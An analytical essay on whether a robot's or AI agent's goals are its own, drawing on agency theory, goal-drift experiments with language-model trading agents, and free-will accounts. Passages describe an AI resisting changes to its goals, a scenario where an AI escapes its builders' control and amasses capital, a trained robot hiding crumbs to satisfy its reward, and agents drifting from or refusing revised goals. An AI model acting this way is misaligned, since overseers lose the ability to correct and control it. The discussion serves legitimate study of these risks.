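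People also have some protection against others changing their goals and beliefs, which the robot lacks. In Castelfranchi's theory, other agents can influence an autonomous agent's goals only indirectly, by giving it a reason to adopt them, and they can't change its beliefs by promises or threats. An owner can pay a cleaner to clean the kitchen but can't pay her to believe that it is clean. An engineer with access to the robot's software could rewrite both its goal and its record of the kitchen directly. Even for people, the protection is incomplete. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, notes that one agent can lead another to adopt a goal that isn't in the other's interest.

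### Goals from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno define autonomous agents as those whose goals come "from within". This definition needs an account of what within the agent produces the goals, which they give with Steve Munroe in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*. In their theory, an autonomous agent generates its goals from motivations, which are basic drives or preferences that don't derive from any further goal. Unlike a goal, a motivation doesn't describe a state of affairs to bring about. For example, greed is a motivation that may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

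Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe represent a motivation by three items, ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is its kind, v is its strength, and b records whether the strength is fixed. Suppose engineers rebuild the kitchen robot with three motivations:

⟨tidiness, 0.4, variable⟩

⟨energy, 0.7, variable⟩

⟨safety, 0.3, fixed⟩

In one simple version of the theory, the strongest motivation takes control, so the robot goes to its charger. Charging lowers its need for energy to 0.1. Tidiness, at 0.4, is now the strongest motivation, so the robot looks for a goal that will reduce it. Luck and colleagues give each autonomous agent a store of known goals, and the agent retrieves the one that will best satisfy its motivations.

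Their framework defines agents broadly. An object has attributes and abilities, and it becomes an agent when it serves a goal, even one that exists only in its user's mind. By this definition, a cup that holds someone's tea is an agent. The cup robot and the kitchen robot are also agents, but none of the three is an autonomous agent, because none has motivations.

Autonomy in this sense is all-or-nothing, because an agent either can generate its own goals or can't, although Luck and colleagues admit in passing that they are ignoring possible degrees of goal generation. Independence comes in degrees, because an agent can rely on others more or less. An academic who can't finish a paper alone depends on her co-authors, but she has lost no autonomy. She might even decide that working under somebody else's direction suits her. If this is right, widening the kitchen robot's instruction one room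 at a time will never bring the robot closer to autonomy.

### The regress argument

Luck and colleagues also argue that there must be autonomous agents if there are any agents at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A thing is an agent only if it serves some goal.
2. An agent that can't generate goals must get its goal from another agent.
3. That other agent either generated the goal or got it from a further agent.
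4. If every agent got its goals from another, the chain would go back for ever.
5. So some agents must generate goals from something that is not itself an adopted goal.

A goal that agents pass to one another must start somewhere. Luck and colleagues call its source a motivation, and they call agents that have motivations autonomous. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show which agent the goal starts with. For an ordinary kitchen robot, that agent is the owner, who likes a clean kitchen or worries about ants.

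The rebuilt robot is a harder case because it has its own motivation to tidy. But somebody gave it that motivation, presumably an engineer whose goal was to sell robots that clean. Luck and colleagues hold that designers can guide and constrain an autonomous agent through the motivations they give it, although nobody can control its autonomy from outside.

This concession creates a problem for the argument. If we trace the tidiness motivation back to the engineer's goal, the chain doesn't start with the robot. If we stop at the motivation regardless of who installed it, an engineer could make the robot autonomous just by deleting "keep the kitchen clean" from its list of goals and adding "tidiness" to its list of motivations, even though its movements might stay exactly the same.

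A defender of the robot's independence can point out that people didn't choose their motivations, such as hunger, either. But evolution is not an agent and has no goals to pass on, so a hungry animal's goal of eating originates with the animal. The robot's goals could have come from the engineer, who does have goals.

How much this difference matters is debatable. If an identical tidiness drive emerged by chance in a simulation that nobody was directing, the two robots would behave alike from then on. It would be strange to call only one of them autonomous because of what an engineer had in mind years earlier. The regress argument explains how a system might produce goals without being given each one, but not whose goals they are.

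### "Buy soap"

Even an ordinary kitchen robot sets some of its own goals. If it runs out of soap, it may add "buy soap" to its list, although its owner never mentioned soap and may not know it is gone.

Planning software has done this sort of thing for decades. Rolf and Crook, in *What if*, observe that such systems routinely create new goals by breaking down the one they start with, but that these sub-goals stay within the design because a designer specified the goal at the top. Castelfranchi's principle that means take their value from their ends makes the dependence easy to calculate. Suppose a clean kitchen is worth 10 to the robot, and soap raises the chance of achieving it from 40% to 90%. The soap is then worth

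(0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5

If the owner moves out and resets the value of a clean kitchen to 0, the soap is worth (0.9 − 0.4) × 0 = 0, and the robot has no reason to buy it. "Buy soap" is the robot's own goal in the sense that the robot worked it out and nobody else had it, but its value comes entirely from the goal the owner supplied. A human cleaner who buys soap for an employer also pursues a means to someone else's end, but she has her own reasons for having the job.

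A subgoal can stop depending on the goal it was adopted to serve. Castelfranchi says new final goals can arise when a means turns into an end, as when a miser who began by saving for old age comes to love the money itself. A robot that kept finding ways to stockpile soap after the family had stopped using it would no longer be serving the goal for which it first bought soap.

Narrow instructions can produce unfamiliar goals too. Rolf and Crook imagine an owner who sends a household robot to get some cash from the bank. The errand takes the robot into traffic, crowds and a queue, and its designers may not have prepared it for any of them. At home it could always pick up any object its owner wanted, so it may lack the concept of property that would keep it from stealing the cash. This narrow errand could take the robot further from its original design than years of general kitchen work.

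Rolf and Crook also consider robots that take the initiative. Such a robot would have a value function, which estimates how good different states of the world would be, including states it has never experienced. The estimate would combine drives such as self-maintenance with social ones like empathy and the wish for acceptance. With no tasks left, the robot might predict that a cake would make its owner happy, and bake one. It would evaluate orders the same way, with obedience as one consideration among several. This is speculation about future machines, and they don't argue that anyone should build them. They point out that the same robot might notice how much the neighbours' barking dog annoys its owner, and injure the dog.

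### Machines that propose their own tasks

Researchers have built systems that choose their own tasks. *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy* (Pianca and Santucci, 2022) describes research on intrinsic motivation, a concept psychologists use to explain why animals and people explore without a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error how to earn a reward, but a programmer decides what the reward is for. A robot with intrinsic motivation looks for things that are new or surprising, or practises whatever it is getting better at.

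Suppose such a robot's success rate has recently risen from 20% to 50% at opening a drawer and from 90% to 92% at stacking plates, but hasn't improved at pouring water. If it picks the task with the greatest recent improvement, it will go back to the drawer. Once it stops improving at that, it will move on to another task. Nobody has told it to open drawers, and its programmers may never have thought of that task.

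Pianca and Santucci call this a first concrete example of artificial autonomy, and they attribute it to the "extreme generality" of a goal such as being curious. This is perhaps the best case for a link between general goals and independence. "Be curious" leaves more open than "keep the kitchen clean" because it doesn't specify what the world should look like afterwards, and the robot's own history of learning determines what it tries next. Yet Pianca and Santucci acknowledge that programmers write the criteria for what counts as new or as progress, and the robot can't decide to stop learning. The researchers also want robots to build up skills that people can later apply to their own tasks.

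Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, applied a similar idea to a language model playing the video game Minecraft. Its standing instruction was to discover as many different things as possible. The software repeatedly gave the model a description of its character's surroundings and possessions, along with lists of completed and failed tasks, and prompted it to propose a next task that wasn't too hard. If the character had collected some wood, for example, the model might propose making a tool from it. The model then wrote a short program to do the task, revised it if it failed, and saved it for reuse once it worked. The model chose the individual tasks to serve a goal that the researchers had set.

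Later agents can act well beyond a game. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own operating instructions, so they could in principle replace a broad directive like Voyager's, which Voyager could not do. But these agents rarely set themselves any long-term work, so an agent that is able to direct itself evidently won't always have goals to pursue.

### What would make a goal the robot's own

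Haselager holds that a system's goals are its own because it has a body and continually tries to keep that body stable. An animal that fails to find food grows weak and eventually dies. A robot told to clean a kitchen is not harmed if the kitchen stays dirty, although its owner may fall ill.

Antonio Chella, another contributor to the collection that Duch and colleagues edited, also thinks that a seriously autonomous agent needs a body to pursue its own goals over a long period. One of his examples is Ecobot, a robot that searches for insects and converts them into energy. A kitchen robot that ran on crumbs would need the crumbs for itself, unlike the ordinary robot, but it would run out of energy if the kitchen stayed clean.

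Chella mentions insects as a difficulty for this approach. Their bodies are superbly suited to their surroundings, but he doesn't regard them as good candidates for autonomy because he thinks they lack cognitive abilities. Goals that harm the body are a more serious problem. A hunger striker's goal is as much her own as any goal could be, even though pursuing it is killing her. Haselager could reply that only a creature with a body to lose can risk it for a cause. Even so, we would need something besides the body to explain why this particular cause is hers.

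Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, focuses on who determined what the system is for, rather than on self-maintenance. She grants that AI systems can pursue goals, set sub-goals and have a minimal kind of agency. But she argues that their top-level goals belong to the people who design, approve and deploy them, and that this would be true even of artificial organisms that could reproduce. A research team might give organisms that ability because it was cheaper than building every generation from scratch, and the team's purposes would then explain the offspring. Her view fits the assumption that AI should provide tools for human goals. *Position Paper* (2025) finds that most work in the field rests on this assumption.

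Popa is mainly concerned with responsibility. Some philosophers believe that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because nobody fully controls or foresees what the machines learn to do. One example is a toy robot that learns to run around an apartment and injures a child. Popa replies that the designers meant the toy to entertain, and that entertainment should not compromise a child's safety. The design and testing should have accounted for this, and we can say so without reconstructing the toy's calculations. Several people may share the responsibility with institutions, such as those that certify products as safe.

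However, the fact that people must answer for a machine doesn't show that its goals are theirs. An owner has to answer for a dog that bites a postman, even though the dog acted on its own initiative. A creator's purpose also doesn't determine what the creation goes on to pursue. A couple may have a child so that someone will take over the farm, and the child may want to be a dentist. Popa can reply that a child's goals come from nature and upbringing, whereas an AI system's come from programming and training that people control. This reply is weakest when the training produces something that nobody wanted.

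In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Richard Ngo distinguishes an agent's design objectives, the things its makers selected it to do well, from the goals the agent itself has. The two can differ. For example, evolution gave insects the instincts to sustain complex societies, but no ant needs to have a flourishing society as its goal.

Suppose engineers train the kitchen robot by rewarding it when a camera detects no crumbs. The cupboards in the training kitchens are locked, so the robot can get rid of crumbs only by cleaning them up. During training, a robot that aims for a clean kitchen would earn the same rewards as one that aims for no visible crumbs. In a home with unlocked cupboards, the second robot could sweep the crumbs into a cupboard and shut the door, which neither its owner nor its engineers would want.

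Ngo expects learned goals to grow in scale as well. A system rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might aim to gather as many as possible in the real world. But he doesn't assume that every capable system has goals. He lists six traits that make a system more goal-directed: awareness of itself as part of the world, planning, judging plans by their outcomes, caring about large-scale effects, internal unity and flexibility. Each comes in degrees, and he doubts that intelligence produces them without training that favours them.

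He does think the breadth of a task matters indirectly. The broader the task, the more valuable it is for a system to work out ways of achieving its goal that nobody trained it to use. Companies that want robots to follow general instructions therefore have a commercial reason to make them more goal-directed.

Ngo's case rests on argument and analogy, not experiments, and crumbs in a cupboard are ambiguous evidence of a goal because the robot may only have a bad habit. If the owner locked the cupboard and the robot tried a drawer, and then the space under the fridge, a goal would become the better explanation. Even then, neither the robot nor its engineers would have chosen that goal. An accident of training can give a robot a goal that no person has, but that alone doesn't show that the goal is the robot's own in the way that a person's cause is hers.

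The three accounts would classify the kitchen robot's goals differently:

| Goal | Haselager | Popa | Ngo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the kitchen clean | Not its own, because its body doesn't depend on it | A goal of the owner and designers | Its own if training gave it that aim |
| Buy soap | Not its own | A sub-goal of a human goal | Its own if it serves an aim that the robot has |
| Recharge the battery | The closest to being its own | A sub-goal of a human goal | Its own if it serves an aim that the robot has |
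| Keep crumbs out of sight | Not its own | A failure of design or training | Its own, although nobody intended it |

Popa's account fits the ordinary kitchen robot best, since that robot has nothing at stake and aims at what its owner asked for. Ngo's is more useful for predicting what a robot will do once it starts pursuing something else. In both accounts, whether a goal is the robot's own doesn't depend on how broad the instruction is. The robot told to put a cup in the sink also has a battery, and faulty training could teach it to aim at something else.

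### "Choose your own goals"

An owner could also try to let the robot set its own goals. In a scenario from a debate about AI risk, the builders of an AI system in 2028 instruct it to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It picks goals that seem harmless, such as exploring ways to make money and making its own components more reliable. With the builders' approval, it also creates models to supervise itself. Three months later it hardly ever consults the builders, and they no longer know how to send it instructions, but the dividends are excellent. Without ever going against its instructions, it eventually controls almost all the capital on earth, for purposes that nobody knows.

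The system obeys its instruction by choosing goals, but it decides independently which goals to choose. Similarly, if a father tells his grown-up daughter to live her own life and she becomes a dentist, she has done what he said, but the choice of dentistry was her own.

Castelfranchi's definition of adoption suggests a test of how independent the system is. If the builders changed their minds and told it to stop choosing goals, it would stop if it had been choosing them only because it believed the builders wanted it to. If it carried on, its goals would no longer depend on the builders' goals. The builders in the scenario can't run this test because they can no longer give the system instructions, even if they still have the formal authority that matters to Ferreira.

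To choose its goals, the system needed some standard for preferring one to another. The instruction didn't contain one, so the standard presumably came from the system's design and training. The goals it picked, money and reliability, also look more like means than ends. Ngo, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists acquiring resources, self-preservation and self-improvement among the things that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. The system may have been pursuing some further end, or it may have had none beyond money and reliability. In either case, the instruction let it act on preferences it already had.

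The breadth of an instruction doesn't determine whether the robot gets to choose the goal. An owner could tell the cup robot, "For the next hour, do whatever you like with this cup." This leaves the goal to the robot, though it covers only one object for one hour. "Keep every kitchen in the city clean for ten years" covers far more but gives the robot no say over the goal. Given its free hour, the cup robot would probably do nothing or carry the cup to the sink.

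## Whether the robot could change the goal it was given

A woman who grew up expecting to run the family bakery may decide at forty that she would rather teach. If the kitchen robot could give up its goal in the same way, it would matter less that the goal came from its owner. The owner can change the goal with a new instruction, but it is less clear whether the robot could change it without one. Several writers on AI have argued that a rational machine almost never would.

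### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have defended similar views. Totschnig calls the reasoning they share "the finality argument". It runs roughly as follows:

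1. The agent judges every option, including changes to itself, by its present final goal.
2. If the agent changes that goal, it becomes less likely to achieve it.
3. The agent takes the option that it judges best.
4. So the agent does not change its final goal.

Suppose the kitchen robot expects a clean kitchen on 90% of days if it keeps its goal, and on 20% of days if it rewrites the goal as "keep the garden tidy". Under its present goal, the options are worth 0.9 and 0.2, so it keeps that goal. Even if it expects to be a superb gardener, a tidy garden has no value under the goal it is using to decide. *Preference stability* makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. In Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, a robot that values only winning at chess resists being made to value checkers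 too, because it would then play less chess.

The argument covers only final goals. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals when it learns something new. The kitchen robot can therefore drop "buy soap" as soon as it finds a full bottle. The argument is also stronger when a goal extends far into the future. A cup robot that will finish in two minutes has little to lose by changing its goal afterwards, whereas a robot with a standing instruction could lose years of clean kitchens. If the argument is sound, a general instruction may give a robot more reason to keep its goal than a narrow one.

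In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argues that a system that examines its own design would want to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, and he thinks it would end up maximising a single utility function. He gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles for ever, spending money and getting nowhere. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent may lose little from some incoherence in its beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit it. A household robot could probably work for years with slightly inconsistent preferences.

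Both writers also allow exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment the stored function is zero. Storing a complicated function might take so many resources that the agent would do better to delete the parts it never expects to use. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to its rivals to deter them from attacking. Omohundro later added that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Bostrom includes agents that want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

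In most of these exceptions, the second premise fails. For example, the owner might plan to scrap the kitchen robot unless it lets her add gardening to its goal. The kitchen might then be clean on 10% of days if the robot refuses and on 60% if it accepts. The robot should accept, but only because accepting serves its present goal. The baker's daughter, by contrast, took up teaching for reasons other than the good of the bakery.

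### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig begins with two objections to the argument, both of which he finds inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes abandon a lifelong cause, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the argument reply that human motives are a jumble left by evolution and upbringing, so people who seem to change their final goal never really had one. The second objection is that refusing to reconsider a goal looks unintelligent. In Bostrom's best-known scenario, for example, an AI system turns the whole universe into paper clips, which seems mad. Bostrom replies that an artificial mind need not share our sense of what is absurd.

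Totschnig mainly disputes an assumption behind the first premise, that what an agent ultimately wants is separate from what it believes about the world. Bostrom expresses this separation in his orthogonality thesis, which states that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Totschnig argues that both the meaning and the validity of a goal depend on the agent's beliefs.

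The point about meaning starts from a question that Totschnig takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen. If an AI system has used up all the paper and all the people, does a bent piece of wire that nobody can use still count as a paper clip? The instruction to make paper clips doesn't settle this. Totschnig argues that more technical wording wouldn't remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. A modern reader given a goal that mentioned "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things released, would wonder what to do. If he is right, the first premise is misleading, because the agent has no fixed standard by which to judge its options. Its aim can shift while the wording stays the same, without the agent having to consider "change my goal" as an option.

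The point about validity contradicts the first premise. Totschnig imagines a general intelligence that understands the world, including its own construction and history. It would also understand that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore judge its goal by the values it recognised, instead of judging everything by the goal. Totschnig considers four possible sources of values: the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will. He expects that a general AI that found values in any of these would change its original goal.

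He claims that such a machine is possible, not that anyone can build one today. A self-driving car's model of the world covers only traffic and stays fixed while the car operates, so its goal can't lose its meaning or validity. Some newer robots use language models trained on information about far more than one domain. But a robot would also have to keep learning while it worked and apply what it learned to its own goal.

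### Whether understanding a goal gives the agent a reason to drop it

Bostrom's paper, written eight years before Totschnig's, contains an answer to the point about validity. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could still plan brilliantly. An AI system could likewise know everything people have written about why goals need justification and go on making paper clips, because nothing in its design connects that knowledge to its actions.

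The values an agent recognises also raise a difficulty. Suppose the kitchen robot stops cleaning because it values the family's happiness and concludes that constant wiping annoys them. If it valued their happiness all along, cleanliness was never its final goal, and a defender of the finality argument can say that its final goal hasn't changed. If it began to value their happiness only later, Totschnig needs to explain how a new belief produced a new motive. People seem to acquire motives this way, but philosophers who follow David Hume hold that a belief can't move anyone to act without some desire.

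Engineers could build in the connection that Bostrom's planner lacks. *Free agents* outlines a design in which an agent starts with its designer's evaluation of states of the world, learns to reason as it learns other skills, and periodically uses that reasoning to update the evaluation. Each update depends on the previous evaluation, what the agent has learned, and how it reasons. In a very simple environment, where reasoning brought no advantage, the agent might never learn to reason and so would never change its values. The design is only a sketch, but it suggests that an intelligent system doesn't have to be built the way the first premise describes.

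Totschnig's claim about possibility therefore seems right, but he goes too far when he says "we can be sure" that a general AI won't pursue just any goal we give it. Whether it pursues the goal will depend on how its makers connect its reasoning to its motives.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent that never questions its goal may still have to reinterpret it. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines what happens when an agent replaces its ontology, its model of what exists and how those things behave. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to the old atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent can't plan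 until it has translated the goal into the new model.

De Blanc tested one method of translation on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program searched for the mapping between the two models that made each as good as possible at predicting the other's movements and observations. In the best of ten runs, the ends of the old corridor matched the ends of the new one, and the new middle location corresponded about equally to the two old inner ones.

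The first row below shows the values this mapping gives for the original goal. The second row shows the values for a different goal, which is to stand at the third of the four old locations.

| Old goal | New location 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand at the third location | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The first translation is the expected one, and it would be odd to say that the agent had chosen a new goal. In the second, the middle of the corridor gets about half the value of the best location, although the programmer never assigned that value to any location. The agent didn't choose this either, since the translation method produced the number. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, the programmer could have the goal translated into every model the agent might adopt. He describes his method as ad hoc,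 and it would take far too much computing for a large model.

Bostrom treats such a translation as a change in how an agent represents its goal. Totschnig thinks reinterpreting a goal counts "for all practical purposes" as full autonomy, mainly because we can't predict how the agent will come to understand the world. But unpredictability doesn't make the result the agent's own decision, since the weather is also hard to predict and involves no decision.

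Totschnig's comparison with interpreting a constitution is more helpful. A judge who decides that an old rule about searching letters also covers email is still trying to follow the rule, whereas a judge who ignores it because she thinks it unjust is relying on some other standard. An agent that reinterprets its goal is like the first judge, because the old goal still determines what counts as a good reading. To choose a new goal, the agent needs a standard that can count against the old one. The two are hard to tell apart when the old goal gives no guidance and the agent has to settle its meaning by some other preference.

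### What the robot might learn about "clean"

Suppose the kitchen robot first takes "clean" to mean "free of visible dirt". One counter has toast crumbs and very few bacteria. Another looks spotless, but somebody has just cut up raw chicken there. The robot wipes the first counter and leaves the second. If it then learns about food poisoning and takes "clean" to mean "safe to prepare food on", it will start with the second counter, even though the instruction is the same.

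Most owners would accept this change, because they would have asked for it themselves if they had thought of the chicken. Totschnig asks whether we should read a goal as its author understood it or as the author would have understood it with better information. The second reading supports the robot that knows about bacteria.

The robot might notice that the kitchen is cleanest when nobody cooks, and lock the door. The owner would reject this even if she knew everything the robot knows, because she wanted a clean kitchen to cook in. The robot has misread the goal, or read it too literally, but it is still pursuing something it calls cleanliness. Suppose instead that it comes to believe that a little dirt is good for children, so it leaves the crumbs where they are. It is now weighing cleanliness against the children's health rather than interpreting "clean". This looks much more like the case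 of the baker's daughter, unless the robot was cleaning for the sake of the children's health in the first place.

"Carry this cup to the sink" leaves less room for reinterpretation. The robot might have to decide whether a cup without a handle is still a cup, but it is unlikely to change its idea of what a sink is, especially in two minutes. The difference arises partly because the task is short and partly because the word "clean" combines appearance, hygiene and custom. Some narrow instructions contain an equally difficult word, as in "put this cup somewhere sensible", while some broad ones avoid such words, as in "keep every surface in the kitchen below 100 on this meter". Even then, problems could arise if people changed their minds about what the meter measures.

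General instructions therefore usually give a robot more opportunity to reinterpret its goal, but they don't make it better able to reject the goal. A robot told to put a cup in the sink, if it had the general understanding that Totschnig imagines, could ask why the cup should be there, just as a robot told to clean the kitchen could ask why the kitchen should be clean.

### Goal drift in language-model agents

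To test whether present AI agents keep to their goals over long tasks, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They first instructed each model either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profits. They then sent it news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal, though none directly ordered it to switch. To give an invented example, a pension trustee might email to complain that the fund's green policy was costing retired people money.

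The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = share of budget in goal-aligned stocks without pressure − share with pressure

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the drift is 0.2. Each test ran 20 times with different random settings, and negative results counted as 0. When the instructions only stated the goal, average drift was between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

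Another test was like telling the kitchen robot to clean only the floor while the builders are in, and then go back to cleaning everything. The agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after just 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64. The agents were more likely to keep old shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new shares.

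To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single piece of text. In most cases, drift fell sharply, so the length of the record alone didn't explain it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more random replies an agent had in its record, the more it failed to act on its goal. This suggests that the models were copying earlier patterns in the record, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

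*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, stronger instructions and a slightly different score. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds under pressure. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal in that test, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the hardest version, which also involved a temporary goal.

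Unclear instructions caused some of the failures. GPT-5-mini often fell short of the goal until the instructions stated that the budget included shares the fund already held. In another test, the researchers rewrote the opening instructions halfway through to change the goal from profit to emissions, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A model can therefore fail to adopt a new goal when instructed to, possibly for the same reason that other models drift from the goal they were given.

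### Why drift is not revision

An agent revises a goal for reasons if it changes the goal because it thinks something counts against it. If it later learned that the reason was false, we would expect it to reconsider. Drift requires neither such a reason nor a readiness to reconsider. Arike and colleagues define drift by behaviour and say explicitly that they make no claims about what goes on inside the models.

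Some evidence suggests that the agents did not revise their goals. In Menon and colleagues' tests, many models correctly identified the goal they were supposed to return to and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the old ones. An agent that had rejected the goal would have had no reason to buy the right stocks. The nonsense replies that disrupted Arike and colleagues' agents also contained no argument that could have persuaded them to change their goal.

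Other results are harder to classify. Messages that appealed to helpfulness, such as those about pension funds, caused more drift than blunt demands did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini at the end of the combined test what its goal was, it usually named one that resembled the competing goal. The model may have responded to the argument about pensions, or its training may have made it responsive to any text that mentions helping people. Even if drift sometimes involves reasons, it doesn't refute the finality argument, which concerns agents that deliberately choose whether to change their goals. A rational agent that expected to drift would take precautions, such as regularly rereading its original instructions.

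Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the instructions told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critically ill patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions. A nurse who put the sickest first would probably be rejecting the rule because patients were dying, but an agent that did so might be either responding to the deaths or copying earlier entries in its record. Its drift score would be the same either way. Researchers could begin to distinguish the two by leaving the record unchanged and telling the agent that every patient would survive the wait. If it then went back to putting insured patients first, it had probably been responding to the deaths.

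## Whether a programmed choice is a genuine choice

If a deterministic program rules out choice, neither household robot ever chooses, whether its owner asked for a clean kitchen or a cup in the sink. But a human brain is a physical system too, and most philosophers don't conclude that people never choose. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers called themselves compatibilists, meaning they think an agent can choose freely even if prior causes fully determine its choices.

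### Three conditions for free will

Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, thinks that sceptics about free will often ask for too much. Nobody can break the laws of nature or control everything that shaped their character, yet judges still distinguish a planned crime from harm that someone causes while sleepwalking. List wants an account of free will that keeps such distinctions. He proposes that an agent has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

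1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, guided by states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether a machine meets these conditions by asking whether we need to describe it as meeting them to explain what it does. He adapts this test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance". For Dennett, anything we can usefully predict by crediting it with beliefs and goals is by definition an intentional system. List thinks this leaves too much to the observer, so he treats a successful explanation only as evidence that the machine meets the conditions.

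List would attribute free will to a system only where describing it as a choosing agent is clearly better than not doing so. A thermostat does not meet this standard, because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well as saying that it "believes" the room is too cold and "chooses" to turn on the heating.

A broad instruction makes this standard easier to meet. An observer could describe the cup robot's two-minute trip as a series of movements and leave out nothing important. After a week with the kitchen robot, the same observer would struggle to predict its actions without saying that it was trying to keep the kitchen clean and had noticed a spill. But if explanatory success is only evidence, the observer has learned more about the kitchen robot without showing that it has a capacity the cup robot lacks. An owner could give one machine the narrow instruction and then the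 general one, and it would be odd if the new instruction gave the machine free will.

The standard is harder to apply than the thermostat example suggests. List also excludes a simple chess computer, because we can describe it as a fixed rule that assigns one next position to each position on the board. However, nobody could write out that rule for every position. A usable version would have to mention the function the computer uses to score moves, and List concedes in a note that one might then say the description still involves choosing. He also says we could attribute free will to a system too complex for any other explanation to be practical. What is practical depends partly on who is explaining, and an engineer with the robot's full records might be able to explain its actions without mentioning goals when its owner could not.

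### A program that seems to have no goal

A machine can appear to have a goal that its program doesn't contain. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander imagines a robot that rolls forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image exceeds a threshold. Anyone watching would say it wants to rid the world of blue things.

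Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot shoots the hologram on every visit and ignores the projector, although only destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue. When he fits a lens that inverts the colours, the robot starts shooting yellow things and does nothing to prevent or correct the change. Adding a separate module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms perfectly, makes no difference, because the program that fires the laser never uses the module. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Any goal of destroying blue things belonged to the people who built the robot.

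Suppose an owner tells a kitchen robot to "keep the kitchen clean", and its program is to scrub any brown patch its camera detects. It would scrub the brown leaf printed on a floor tile every day, and if gravy splashed on its lens, it would scrub the whole room without wiping the lens. Nothing inside the robot represents a clean kitchen. A robot told to fetch a cup would have a better claim to intentional agency, despite its narrower instruction, if it tried another route when a chair blocked the first and picked the cup up again after dropping it.

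A robot that shoots at a hologram may still have a goal. A reader of the post suggests a second robot that behaves identically to the first. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot has a goal, and it shoots at the hologram because its prediction is wrong. We could tell the two robots apart by altering that prediction. If the second robot no longer expected shooting to change a cell's colour, it would have no reason to fire, whereas the first robot has no prediction to alter.

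Many newer robots run on neural networks trained partly on text, and critics doubt whether such networks have beliefs. A language model may give different answers when a question is reworded, which suggests that it is only producing words that fit the preceding ones. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text, so a model could acquire them as a by-product of training. They consider this largely an empirical matter. List also cites evidence from Gurnee and Tegmark that language models contain individual neurons that reliably encode places and times.

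Another objection is that such states mean nothing to the machine. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes intentional states that mean something to the subject who has them from "derived" intentionality, which users or interpreters attribute to a system. The word "soap" on a shopping list refers to soap only because people read it that way. The robot's map of the kitchen may be similar, although it steers the robot round the table without anyone reading it. Whether steering is enough for meaning is a long-standing dispute, but the size of the map doesn't affect it, so if a map of one table means nothing to the cup robot, a map of the whole kitchen means nothing to the kitchen robot either.

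### How a deterministic robot could have alternatives

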